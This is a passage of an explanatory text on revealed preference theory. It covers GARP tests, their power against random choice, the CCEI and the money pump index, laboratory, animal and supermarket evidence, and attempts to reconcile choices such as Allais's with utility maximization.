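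The theorem also assumes that goods can be bought in any quantity, however small. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where they can't. A consumer buys one unit of good 1 for 3 when good 2 costs 2, and later buys one unit of good 2 for 3 when good 1 costs 2. These choices violate GARP. But if she can only buy whole units and has 3 to spend each time, she may still be maximizing the total number of units, because buying the cheaper good would have left her with 1, which is not enough for a second unit of either good.

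This excuse does not apply to Maria's second dataset, because her €2 would have bought a whole loaf or apple. It also fails if the consumer can spend her change on a divisible good that the economist has not recorded. Matthew Polisson and John Quah proved in 2013 that purchases of indivisible goods satisfy GARP when the consumer maximizes an overall utility that always increases with the unrecorded divisible good.

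### Infinite lists of purchases

Afriat's result that assuming concavity adds no testable restriction holds only when the list of choices is finite. Reny extended the theorem to lists of any size, including complete demand functions, and found that satisfying GARP is still equivalent to having a rationalizing utility function. So if a demand function does not come from utility maximization, some finite number of choices would be enough to prove it.

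GARP no longer guarantees a continuous or concave utility function. In one of Reny's examples, both goods first cost 1, and the consumer buys one unit of good 1 on one occasion and one unit of good 2 on another. She could have afforded either one both times, so they have equal utility. At prices (1, 2), she then makes an endless series of purchases: (1.5, 0), (1, 1/3), (3/4, 1/2) and so on, each costing more than the last. Each time, she could have bought any earlier bundle for less, so utility rises throughout the series, starting above that of one unit of good 1. The bundles approach one unit of good 2, so a continuous utility function would have to rank that above one unit of good 1, which contradicts their equal utility.

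The bundles get closer and closer to one unit of good 2, which has only the same utility as one unit of good 1, so utility must drop suddenly in the limit. Every utility function that rationalizes the data has this jump, so continuity is a testable restriction when the data are infinite. Reny does not suggest that this matters in practice, since real datasets are always finite.

### Choices without prices

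Local non-satiation needs a notion of nearby bundles, which a canteen menu does not have. In *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) replace local non-satiation with a dominance order, a list of comparisons that the economist assumes everyone makes the same way. For instance, a large soup might dominate a small one. They note that without such an order, indifference among all options again fits every record that contains one choice per menu.

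With a dominance order, a choice can reveal a preference over something that was not on the menu. Suppose Maria takes pasta when she could have had a large soup, and the next day takes a small soup when she could have had pasta. Her first choice means pasta is at least as good as a large soup and therefore better than a small one. Her second choice means a small soup is at least as good as pasta. Nishimura and colleagues prove that a ranking that respects the dominance order rationalizes the choices if and only if the choices contain no such circle with a strict step. Unlike Richter's condition, this one doesn't require Maria to report all the dishes she would have accepted.

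The choice of dominance order determines how much the test can detect. Dziewulski and colleagues illustrate this with a single purchase, in which a person buys claims to money that depend on which of two equally likely events occurs. We can think of these claims as tickets. A ticket that pays €1 if a coin lands heads costs 2 tokens, and a ticket that pays €1 if it lands tails costs 1 token. The person spends 2 tokens on one heads ticket.

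A single purchase always satisfies GARP. But the same 2 tokens would have bought two tails tickets, which have the same chance of winning and pay twice as much. One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money and a better chance of reaching some. If we assume that people prefer the dominant gamble, this one purchase refutes the hypothesis.

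### Expected utility

Expected utility excludes still more. Suppose the person buys 4 heads tickets and 5 tails tickets when heads tickets cost 3 tokens each and tails tickets cost 1. When heads tickets cost 1 token and tails tickets cost 2, the person buys 6 heads tickets and 3 tails tickets. Neither bundle was affordable when the person bought the other, so the purchases satisfy GARP. They are also consistent with stochastic dominance.

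Yet no one who maximizes expected utility with a concave utility of money would make both purchases, if the coin is fair and tickets come in fractions:

1. On the first occasion she could have given up a cent if the coin landed heads to gain three cents if it landed tails. She did not, so an extra cent must be worth at least three times as much to her when she has €4 as when she has €5.
2. On the second occasion she could have given up two cents in the case of heads to gain one in the case of tails. So an extra cent is worth at most twice as much when she has €3 as when she has €6.
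3. Concavity means that an extra cent is never worth more to her when she is richer. A cent at €3 is then worth at least as much as one at €4, which is worth at least three times as much as one at €5, and so at least three times as much as one at €6. This contradicts the second step.

Concavity matters here, although it did not for ordinary purchases. As Polisson and Renou explain, the utilities in an expected utility calculation are cardinal, so we can't shrink the gaps between them to fit the data.

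The argument also assumes that we know the probabilities. If the person believes that heads is twice as likely as tails, both purchases maximize expected utility when, for example, an extra cent is worth 4 units of utility to her at €3, 3 units at €4, 2 units at €5 and 1 unit at €6. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito worked out in 2015 which datasets are consistent with expected utility when the economist does not know the probabilities.

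## How much a passed test shows

Maria's purchases in the first dataset of the previous section passed GARP, but she could hardly have failed, because neither bundle was within her budget when she bought the other. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out that when data pass, it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that the conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". To tell which, we need to know how much behavior the test could have rejected.

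### Budgets have to cross

A pair of purchases can violate GARP only if the two budget lines cross. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) point out in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that if one budget lies entirely inside the other, no choices would produce a violation.

Rising incomes can make the test impossible to fail. Suppose Maria has €10 when a loaf costs €2 and an apple €1. By her second trip, the two prices have swapped and her income has risen to €21. If she spends it all, even the bundle that would have been cheapest at the old prices, 10.5 apples, would have cost €10.50. She could not have afforded any of her possible second purchases on the first trip, so she will pass however erratically she shops.

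Annual surveys of household spending often have this problem. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford, who noted that tests on annual data may be quite weak because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Blundell and his coauthors therefore estimated how purchases change with income and used this to project each year's choices onto budgets that cross. This makes the test more demanding, but some of the choices it tests are then estimates of what people would have bought.

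### A shopper who chooses at random

There are many ways of not maximizing, so the power of a test depends on which one it is measured against. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used such consumers to measure the power of GARP tests. A computer takes the budgets that the subjects faced, picks a random bundle on each and checks whether the choices violate GARP. The power of the test is the proportion of simulated consumers who fail over many repetitions.

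For Maria's two trips, with €10 each time and prices of (2, 1) and then (1, 2), we can do this by hand:

1. On the first trip the random shopper spends a share s of her money on loaves, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. She gets 5s loaves and 10(1 − s) apples.
2. At the second trip's prices this bundle costs 20 − 15s. That is within €10 only if s is at least 2/3, which has a probability of 1/3.
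3. By the same reasoning, her second bundle was affordable on the first trip only if she spends at least two thirds of her money on apples, which also has a probability of 1/3.
4. A violation requires both, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

A shopper with no preferences at all therefore passes 8 times in 9. If Maria passes too, we have learned very little about her.

Adding more crossing budgets makes the test much more powerful. Suppose the shopper makes a third trip, again with €10, when loaves and apples both cost €1.50. All three budget lines cross at 3⅓ loaves and 3⅓ apples. She violates GARP if she buys more than 3⅓ loaves on one trip and fewer on another when loaves were relatively cheaper. Her chance of buying more than 3⅓ loaves is 1/3 on the trip when loaves are dearest, 1/2 on the new trip and 2/3 on the trip when they are cheapest. She passes if she buys more than 3⅓ on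 no trip, only on the trip when loaves are cheapest, on the two trips when they are cheapest, or on all three. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which add up to 2/3. She therefore fails with probability 1/3, so the third trip triples the test's power from 1/9 to 1/3.

Well-designed experiments do much better than this. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that random choosers would violate GARP 75 percent of the time on the budgets of an experiment about sharing money with a partner. The figure is 91 percent for an experiment about gambles, mainly because it used more budgets. The canteen is also a fairly strong test if we rule out ties. Someone who picks dishes at random from its four menus is equally likely to produce any of the 24 patterns, and 18 of them (75 percent) fail the test.

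Adding goods has the opposite effect. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behavior that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. They assume that price changes stay within fixed bounds and keep differing between goods. In their example with two budgets, adding a third good raises the share from 40/49, or about 82 percent, to about 95 percent.

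This is because every circle contains at least one bundle that would have been too expensive at the other prices if the shopper had divided her money evenly between goods. To complete the circle, she has to shift her spending towards the goods that were cheap at those other prices. With hundreds of goods, very few random baskets shift it far enough, much as very few long runs of coin tosses are nearly all heads.

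The problem may lie as much with the random shopper as with the theory. Someone who always divides her money evenly among goods is maximizing a utility function, the product of the quantities. With enough goods, a random shopper's basket costs nearly the same at other prices as an evenly divided one would. So the random shopper passes partly because, on the costs that GARP compares, she is close to a maximizer.

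### Random compared with what people actually do

Even with two goods, uniformly random choice may be the wrong comparison. Andreoni and colleagues object that it ignores what we know about how people choose. If the budgets cross far from the bundles people buy, the test would probably miss any failure to maximize, even though random choosers often fail it.

Bronars also tried centering the random choices on the shares real subjects spent, which cuts the test's power from 75 to 44 percent on the sharing budgets. Andreoni and colleagues prefer to build artificial subjects from real choices. They pool the bundles subjects chose on each budget, draw one bundle per budget from the pool, and count how often the resulting set of choices violates GARP.

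Suppose one shopper prefers loaves and buys (4, 2) on the first trip and (8, 1) on the second, while another prefers apples and buys (1, 8) and then (2, 4). Each satisfies GARP. Of the four ways to combine a first purchase with a second, only (4, 2) with (2, 4) violates it, so the test's power is 25 percent. If both shoppers had divided their money more evenly, say by buying (2.5, 5) and then (5, 2.5), or (2, 6) and then (6, 2), no combination would violate GARP and the power would be zero. Using the uniform random shopper instead gives a power of 11 percent in both cases.

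But this method can overstate how much one person's choices vary, since someone who strongly prefers loaves on Monday is unlikely to strongly prefer apples on Tuesday. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also propose drawing mostly from subjects who chose similarly on the other budgets. The researcher must decide how similar they have to be, and there is no clearly best answer.

### Predictive success

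The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to judge a theory by

predictive success = r − a,

where r is the proportion of subjects who pass and a is the share of all possible behavior that the theory allows. Beatty and Crawford applied this to GARP, for which a is the pass rate of uniformly random shoppers. On Maria's two trips a is 8/9, so the theory scores only 1/9 even if everybody passes. With the third trip it could score 1/3. On the sharing budgets, where 91 percent of subjects passed, it scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66.

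This measure quantifies the charge of vacuity. If we allow a constant utility function, everyone passes, but the theory also allows every possible choice, so its predictive success is 1 − 1 = 0. A negative score means that people pass less often than shoppers choosing at random would.

Selten derived the subtraction from axioms. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, observe that other axioms would lead to other formulas, so the exact score deserves less weight than the principle that a pass rate means little by itself. The score also has the weaknesses of the random shopper, since a assumes that all ways of dividing a budget are equally likely.

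### How badly the data fail

Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) in 1973 to measure how far data are from passing GARP. To calculate it, we shrink every budget to the same fraction e of what the consumer spent, and count a bundle as rejected only if it fits within the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds. In Maria's second dataset, she buys (4, 2) and then (2, 4), and each bundle would have cost €8 on the other trip. The violation disappears only once the €10 budgets shrink to €8, because neither bundle is then strictly cheaper than the other trip's budget, so her CCEI is 0.8.

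Andreoni and colleagues apply the same idea to passes by asking how much larger the budgets would have to be to produce a violation. In the first dataset, each bundle would have cost €12.50 on the other trip, so the budgets would have to grow by just over 25 percent.

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could make from the inconsistency. A trader who knew Maria's habits could buy each bundle at the prices where it costs €8 and sell it to her at the prices where she pays €10. The trader would make €4 in total, and dividing that by her total spending of €20 gives an index of 0.2.

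The two measures needn't agree. In each row of this table, Maria spends €10 per trip.

| First purchase (prices) | Second purchase (prices) | Cost of second bundle on first trip | Cost of first bundle on second trip | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) at (2, 1) | (2, 4) at (1, 2) | €8 | €8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (4, 8) at (0.5, 1) | (10, 0) at (1, 0.5) | €5 | €8 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
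| (4, 2) at (2, 1) | (3⅓, 3⅓) at (1, 2) | €10 | €8 | 1 | 0.1 |

The second row is an example from Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), with the amounts multiplied by ten. Breaking a circle requires breaking only its weakest link, so the CCEI reflects the €2 difference on the second trip but not the €5 difference on the first. The money pump index includes both differences.

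In the third row the purchases violate GARP, yet the CCEI is 1, the highest possible score, because one of the two comparisons is an exact tie and shrinking the budgets even slightly removes that comparison. The money pump index avoids this problem, but Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that it can change abruptly. If Maria had bought slightly more bread on the second trip and correspondingly less apple, there would be no violation and the index would drop from 0.1 to 0.

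Economists often say that a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20 percent of her income. Echenique thinks this is a mistake. Waste implies that she could have achieved the same thing for less, but no utility function fits her choices, so it is unclear what "the same thing" would be. If it means the same bundles, in the second row she could have bought them for €13 instead of €20 by swapping the trips, so the waste would be 35 percent.

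In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the CCEI more carefully, in terms of cost. Take the utility function min{2a + b, a + 2b} from the previous section. On the first trip Maria paid €10 for (4, 2), which has a utility of 8, but she could have had the same utility for €8 by buying (2, 4). The same is true of the second trip with the goods exchanged, so she overspends by 20 percent of her budget each time. With any other well-behaved utility function, she overspends by at least that much on at least one trip. The CCEI thus measures her overspending under the utility function most favorable to her.

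Polisson and Quah see no problem with interpreting the index this way. The interpretation suits grocery data particularly well, because shoppers can spend money saved on food on things the economist has not recorded. Echenique had already recommended an earlier version of their wording as more precise than talk of waste. The two sides seem to agree on what the number means, and the criticism applies mainly to papers that omit the qualifications.

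Comparing people is harder to defend. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob have the same two sets of tastes, one strongly favoring the first of two goods and the other strongly favoring the second. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. In an example with four goods, a person whose two sets of tastes differ more can even get the higher score. This example is also a problem for the money pump index.

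There is also no obvious threshold for an acceptable CCEI. Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons". Simulations by Andreoni and colleagues imply that 41 percent of uniformly random choosers would reach it on the sharing budgets and 20 percent on the gambling budgets. A CCEI, like a pass, should therefore be compared with the results of random choice.

### Theories that come as formulas

Selten's measure works for GARP because a computer can tell exactly which choices the theory allows. But many economic theories are formulas with a few adjustable parameters. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains that the measure is uninformative for these because the exact predictions of such a formula form something like a curve in a room, which takes up none of the room's volume. Every formula then appears to rule out everything, even one whose curve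 winds so tightly that it comes close to every point in the room.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, therefore measure how closely a theory can approximate behavior. They generate artificial datasets at random, subject to basic constraints such as that people prefer a better chance of more money. They fit the theory to each dataset as well as possible and average the errors. Then

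restrictiveness = average error of the theory ÷ average error of a simple baseline.

A theory that can fit anything has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that fits artificial data no better than the baseline has a restrictiveness of 1. To see how this differs from Selten's measure, imagine each dataset as a point in a square. One theory allows every point above the diagonal, and another allows alternate cells of a fine grid, like the black squares of a chessboard. Each allows half of the square. But every point the second theory rules out is close to one it allows, so its restrictiveness is only about 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first.

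Fudenberg and colleagues pair this with completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves on real data. They tested two theories on the sums of money that people considered as good as various gambles. Completeness was 95 percent for cumulative prospect theory, which replaces probabilities with distorted weights, and 27 percent for disappointment aversion, in which disappointing outcomes count extra. However, prospect theory also fitted the artificial data much better. Although it has only three parameters, it ruled out little beyond the basic constraints, so some of its success on the real data reflects its flexibility.

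Einsiedler replies that economists who use prospect theory do not consider all parameter values equally plausible. She treats the values that the existing literature supports as part of the theory, and draws from them instead of fitting the parameters to the new data. Measured this way, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion, and it keeps 66 percent of its fitted completeness, compared with 3 percent for disappointment aversion. The formulas exclude little conceivable behavior, but the parameter values exclude most of what the formulas allow.

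## What tests on people and animals have found

In 1982 Varian tested his method of checking GARP on annual figures for total US consumption since the Second World War and found no violations. This is unsurprising because budget lines rarely cross in national data, as Blundell, Browning and Crawford note in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*.

Violations in national data would have been hard to interpret too. Suppose Maria likes only bread and her neighbor Tom likes only apples. When a loaf costs €2 and an apple €1, Maria has €8 and buys 4 loaves, while Tom has €2 and buys 2 apples. Then the prices swap and so do their incomes, so Maria buys 2 loaves for €2 and Tom buys 4 apples for €8. Both get as much as they can of the only good they like. But together they buy 4 loaves and 2 apples, then 2 loaves and 4 apples, which violated WARP when Maria made the same purchases alone.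 Crawford and De Rock point out that even if national totals satisfy GARP, the utility function that fits them has no connection with the preferences of the people in the country.

Surveys of household spending have the same problem, since couples often share a budget without sharing tastes. Several found inconsistent behavior, but Sippel's (1997) *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* gives further reasons not to rely on them. Tastes change over months, people with freezers don't buy meat every week, and households misreport what they buy.

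Raymond Battalio and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in 1973, in a psychiatric hospital where 38 patients earned tokens for work and spent them in a store. The researchers changed prices sharply from week to week, and about half of the patients made inconsistent purchases. However, errors in counting the goods might explain all but two of these cases, and some patients could shop outside the hospital.

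### An hour in the laboratory

Sippel wanted an experiment in which prices varied widely and tastes had no time to change. Between 1993 and 1995, 42 students came one at a time to a laboratory in Bonn. Each student first filled in ten order sheets with different prices and budgets, choosing from eight goods: music videos, a computer game, magazines, cola, orange juice, coffee, candy and snacks. This typically took 30 to 40 minutes. Sippel then drew one sheet at random and supplied the goods on it, and the student spent an hour in the laboratory with nothing to do except consume them. The random draw gave students a reason to treat every sheet as if it were the only one, provided that what they wanted on one sheet did not depend on what they had written on the others.

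Of the 42 students, 24 violated GARP. The test was fairly powerful: Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, report that random choosers would fail 61 percent of the time in one of Sippel's two experiments and 97 percent in the other. (They also give the students' failure rate as 95 percent, which does not match Sippel's own figures.)

So utility maximization, as economists test it, is not empty, because most of these students made choices that it rules out. The usual explanations for such choices don't apply here, since the students' tastes had little time to change and cola was the same drink on every sheet. GARP also allows for indifference between bundles. In the first experiment, two of the ten sheets were identical except that all prices and the budget were 15 percent higher on one. Eleven of the 12 students ordered different bundles on these two sheets, which violates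 WARP. But six of the eleven did nothing else inconsistent, so they may have liked both bundles equally.

Most of the violations were small. If we ignore any that would disappear when budgets shrink by 5 percent, only 4 of the 42 students remain inconsistent. Sippel objected that a more lenient test also catches fewer people who aren't maximizing anything. In *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency* (1996), he argued that tests with such an allowance have no power against random demand. This can't be true of every set of budgets, since most random choosers in the simulations by Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh had a CCEI below 0.95. But his argument is a good reason not to treat 0.95 as nearly perfect.

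Sippel also checked whether mistakes in filling in the sheets could explain the failures. He altered the orders one at a time, moving money from one good to another and sometimes doubling the quantity of a good. These changes could make the choices of students with only one or two violations consistent, but students with many violations stayed inconsistent.

### Children, generosity and spite

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) offered schoolchildren and undergraduates small bags of potato chips and boxes of juice. Each of 11 pages listed three to seven bundles, and participants circled their favorite on every page. At the end, the experimenters picked a page, and participants kept the bundle they had circled on it.

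Andreoni and Miller asked economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. A token might be worth three points if the student kept it and one if the partner received it, or the other way round, so the price of giving varied between budgets. Each point was worth 10 cents.

| Experiment | Participants | Budgets | Satisfied GARP | Artificial choosers who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
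| Harbaugh and colleagues | 31 second graders (about 7 years old) | 11 | 26% | 98% |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | 42 sixth graders (about 11) | 11 | 62% | 98% |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | 55 undergraduates (about 21) | 11 | 65% | 98% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 142 students | 8 | 91% | 78% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 34 students | 11 | 85% | 95% |

The artificial choosers in the first three rows drew from bundles that real participants had picked, while the ones in the last two rows chose uniformly at random. Even the youngest children did far better than the artificial choosers. Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11 but hardly at all after that. Harbaugh and colleagues found no correlation between mathematical ability and choosing rationally. They caution against concluding that only 26 percent of second graders can choose rationally, because some children who passed might fail a harder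 test.

The students in the sharing experiment came very close to perfect consistency. Of the 18 who violated GARP, 14 would have passed with arbitrarily small changes to their choices. One reason may be that people dividing money tend to follow simple rules, such as keeping everything or splitting the payoffs equally, and anyone who sticks to such a rule will pass. Andreoni and Miller found that 43 percent of the students followed one of three rules exactly.

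Only 40 of the 176 students kept every token, so most of those who passed were not just maximizing their own earnings. Some people's preferences include spite. In the session with 34 students, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many points each person would get and let the student choose what a point was worth to both of them, from nothing to 10 cents. If a student had 10 points and her partner had 130, choosing 6 cents instead of 10 cut her own earnings from $1 to $0.60 and her partner's from $13 to $7.80. About 23 percent of the students had such preferences, for which more money is not always better. A utility function can represent these preferences as easily as greed or generosity.

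People's choices about giving also tend to be consistent outside the laboratory. In a field experiment on charitable giving, Adena, Huck and Rasul found that preferences satisfying the revealed preference axioms could account for the behavior of at least 80 percent of people.

### Rats and pigeons

The economist John Kagel and colleagues tested the theory on animals that pressed levers for food. An animal's income was the number of presses the experimenters allowed it, and the amount of food per press determined the price. Each budget lasted about two weeks, until consumption had settled. The experimenters then changed the prices and adjusted the number of presses so that the animal could still obtain its old bundle. An animal that satisfies WARP will not respond by consuming more of the good that has become relatively more expensive.

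According to Harbaugh and colleagues, 87 percent of the rats and 81 percent of the pigeons consumed less of that good. This test is much easier to pass than the ones on humans because it compares only two budgets. If the old bundle lies in the middle of the new budget line, an animal choosing at random would pass half the time. Sippel adds that the animals' tastes could have changed between budgets. Still, both pass rates are well above one half, and we can explain them without supposing that pigeons weigh up their options, so consistent behavior is poor evidence of deliberation.

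### Gambles and wealth

Experimenters can give people many budgets quickly by having them choose between gambles. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants had a budget to spend on points in two accounts, and points usually cost more in one account than in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out the points in one of its two accounts, each of which was equally likely to be chosen.

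The Dutch panel's average CCEI was 0.881. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Choi and others published in 2007, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, and 60 of them scored above 0.95. Their test was also more demanding, because they faced 50 budgets instead of 25. In the Dutch panel, people with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher on average than those with low incomes. More educated people scored 2.6 points higher than less educated people, men 2.4 points higher than women, and the young 5.1 points higher than the old.

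Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. Households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances had a CCEI one standard deviation higher. The main estimate comes from 517 households and is fairly imprecise, though chance alone would be unlikely to produce it (p = 0.017). The link remained after accounting for household income in earlier years.

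Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. They may be right, but revealed preference theory does not predict the link, since someone who spends every euro the day it arrives can satisfy GARP perfectly. A third factor, such as comfort with numbers on a screen, could help people both score well and manage their money.

Exact consistency becomes rare in long experiments. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) reanalyze a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870.

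Utility maximization was strictly false of most of these people, but it still helped to predict their choices. Aguiar and Kashaev took an Amazon forecasting model already trained on many kinds of time series, and trained it further on 50,000 artificial consumers whose choices satisfied GARP. They then used it to predict each real person's later choices from their first 35. The extra training reduced the error by 31 percent for the next choice, and by 17 to 18 percent for the next 5, 10 or 15.

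### Supermarket shoppers

Store records show what people buy with their own money. Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index in 2011 and applied it to households' food purchases. They found many violations of GARP, most of them small. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CCEI of 0.976 for these households.

Chen and colleagues compared the same people's choices in a supermarket and in an experiment. They took two years of records from a Chinese supermarket chain and grouped each shopper's meat and vegetable purchases by month, giving 24 observations per shopper. They also recruited 1,055 of these shoppers to choose among gambles under 22 budgets. The average CCEI was almost identical, at 0.946 for groceries and 0.941 for gambles. About 16 percent of the shoppers satisfied GARP exactly in the supermarket and 28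 percent in the experiment.

But a shopper's score in the supermarket was essentially uncorrelated with her score in the experiment on all four measures of consistency that Chen and colleagues tried. In a second experiment, with 302 other shoppers, scores for gambling, sharing money and buying food were somewhat correlated with one another (0.25 to 0.41).

The grocery scores may not measure much. Chen and colleagues made 10,000 random versions of each shopper's record by shuffling the shares of her spending that went to meat and vegetables across the 24 months. They counted her as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled records had a CCEI at least as high as the real one's. By this standard, 77 percent of people were approximate maximizers in the experiment but only 23 percent in the supermarket.

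This comparison is a little unfair to steady shoppers. Someone who spends exactly half of her food budget on meat every month satisfies GARP, but shuffling her months changes nothing, so every shuffled record ties with the real one and she fails. Another problem is that the price of meat each month is an average over the items the shopper bought, so it rises if she switches from chicken to beef, even if the store's prices stay the same. Some of the apparent inconsistency could come from changes like this.

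### Whether consistency is a stable trait

We can't learn much about a person from a high score if people who score well once don't score well when they repeat the experiment. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) tested this with new and existing data on more than 1,600 participants and found that the usual measures had moderate to poor reliability. They attribute this mainly to small differences between people rather than to large measurement errors.

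Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from error).

Suppose people's typical CCEIs have a standard deviation of 0.03, and random slips add an error with the same standard deviation. The reliability is then 0.0009 ÷ 0.0018 = 0.5. If the standard deviation of typical CCEIs doubles to 0.06 and the error stays the same, the reliability rises to 0.0036 ÷ 0.0045 = 0.8. A test on students who nearly all score above 0.9 can therefore show that the group's choices are far from random but still rank its members poorly. A more varied group, such as the Dutch panel, may be easier to rank.

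Supermarket scores are not very stable either. Chen and colleagues compared scores from different years for 938 shoppers and found correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

Random error in a score normally weakens its correlations with other things, so poor reliability does not explain the link between CCEI and wealth. Poor reliability is a better reason to doubt that an employer or a bank can use one person's CCEI to judge how well that person makes decisions.

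### Consistent but bad choices

People can also choose consistently and still waste money, for example by buying heads tickets when tails tickets cost half as much. Suppose a participant in the Dutch experiment always puts everything into the first account. Her choices satisfy GARP perfectly because they maximize her points in that account. But if she has 10 tokens, and a point costs 2 tokens in the first account and 1 in the second, she gets only 5 points instead of 10.

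To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped. The mirror image of this participant's choice is 5 points in the second account when points there cost 2 tokens and points in the first cost 1. At each set of prices, the other bundle would have cost only 5 of her 10 tokens, so her CCEI falls from 1 to 0.5. Across the panel, adding the mirror images reduced the average CCEI from 0.881 to 0.733. Part of this drop reflects ordinary mistakes rather than dominated gambles, because doubling the number of choices gives those mistakes more chances to cause a violation. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants put nearly everything into the same account every time.

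People can also pass these tests by following a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Geoffroy de Clippel and others, in which people whose choices were consistent with utility maximization often relied on simple rules that imitate it. Someone who follows such a rule may not have preferences that match the utility function an economist would infer.

Harbaugh and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They had first planned to compare the children with economics graduate students and faculty, who knew revealed preference theory. In interviews afterwards, the economists said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the chips and juice they preferred. Most chose bundles at the ends of the budget line, knowing that this would guarantee a pass. The others committed some violations.

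## Ways to make any behavior fit a utility function

More than half of the students in Sippel's laboratory violated GARP, but this counts against utility maximization only if they cared about nothing except how much cola, coffee and candy they would get. A defender of the hypothesis can always say that they cared about something else too, though some versions of this reply are consistent with far more behavior than others.

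### Hidden costs and pleasures

One way is to suppose that an option has a drawback or pleasure that the economist left out. Hodgson imagines an experiment in which someone prefers option A, with an expected value of $4, to option B, with an expected value of $5. The person isn't maximizing expected money, but if they enjoy losing or seeing other people win, A may well give them more utility.

Appealing to a hidden pleasure excuses fewer choices than it seems to. Suppose Maria picks A and, apart from this pleasure, cares only about expected money. If the pleasure is worth $1.50 to her, A is worth $5.50 in total, so she should switch to B once B's expected value rises above $5.50. We can measure the pleasure by finding the point at which she switches, then use that figure to predict whether she will choose A over a third option.

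A hidden pleasure that always comes with the same option can't explain circular choices either. Suppose Maria picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. Whatever we add to or subtract from each fruit's utility, each fruit ends up with a single total. To fit her choices, the apple's total would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's, which is impossible.

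To rule out hidden pleasures altogether, an experimenter has to assume that money outweighs everything else, which Vernon Smith's rules were meant to ensure. Testing whether someone's choices form a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, requires only the weaker assumption that each option has the same hidden pleasures and drawbacks every time it appears.

Without that weaker assumption, hidden costs can make much more behavior fit a utility function. The best-known case is a pair of choices that the French economist Allais published in 1953. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) describes them as follows, with prizes in millions of francs.

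| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of 500, 90% chance of nothing |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But the only difference between the two choices is that, in both options of the second, an 89 percent chance of nothing replaces an 89 percent chance of 100 million. This lowers both expected utilities by the same amount, so someone who maximizes expected utility can't prefer the safer option in one case and the riskier one in the other.

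Now suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1 and 500 million a utility of 2. The riskier option has the higher expected utility in both choices, 1.09 against 1 in the first and 0.2 against 0.11 in the second. But a person who ended up with nothing after turning down a certain 100 million might regret it bitterly. If we give that outcome a utility of −10, the expected utility of the riskier option in the first choice falls to 0.99, below the certain option's 1, and Allais's choices now maximize expected utility. We can't make this change if we assume that winning nothing is the same outcome in both choices.

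Baccelli and Mongin doubt that redescribing outcomes can reconcile the choices Allais described with the axiom he attacked. When they develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they can keep the axiom or reproduce the choices, but not both.

### Pleasure in the choosing

Another way is to assign utility to the act of choosing, as the political theorists did when they supposed that people enjoy voting. Maria's utility then depends on what she does as well as what she ends up with.

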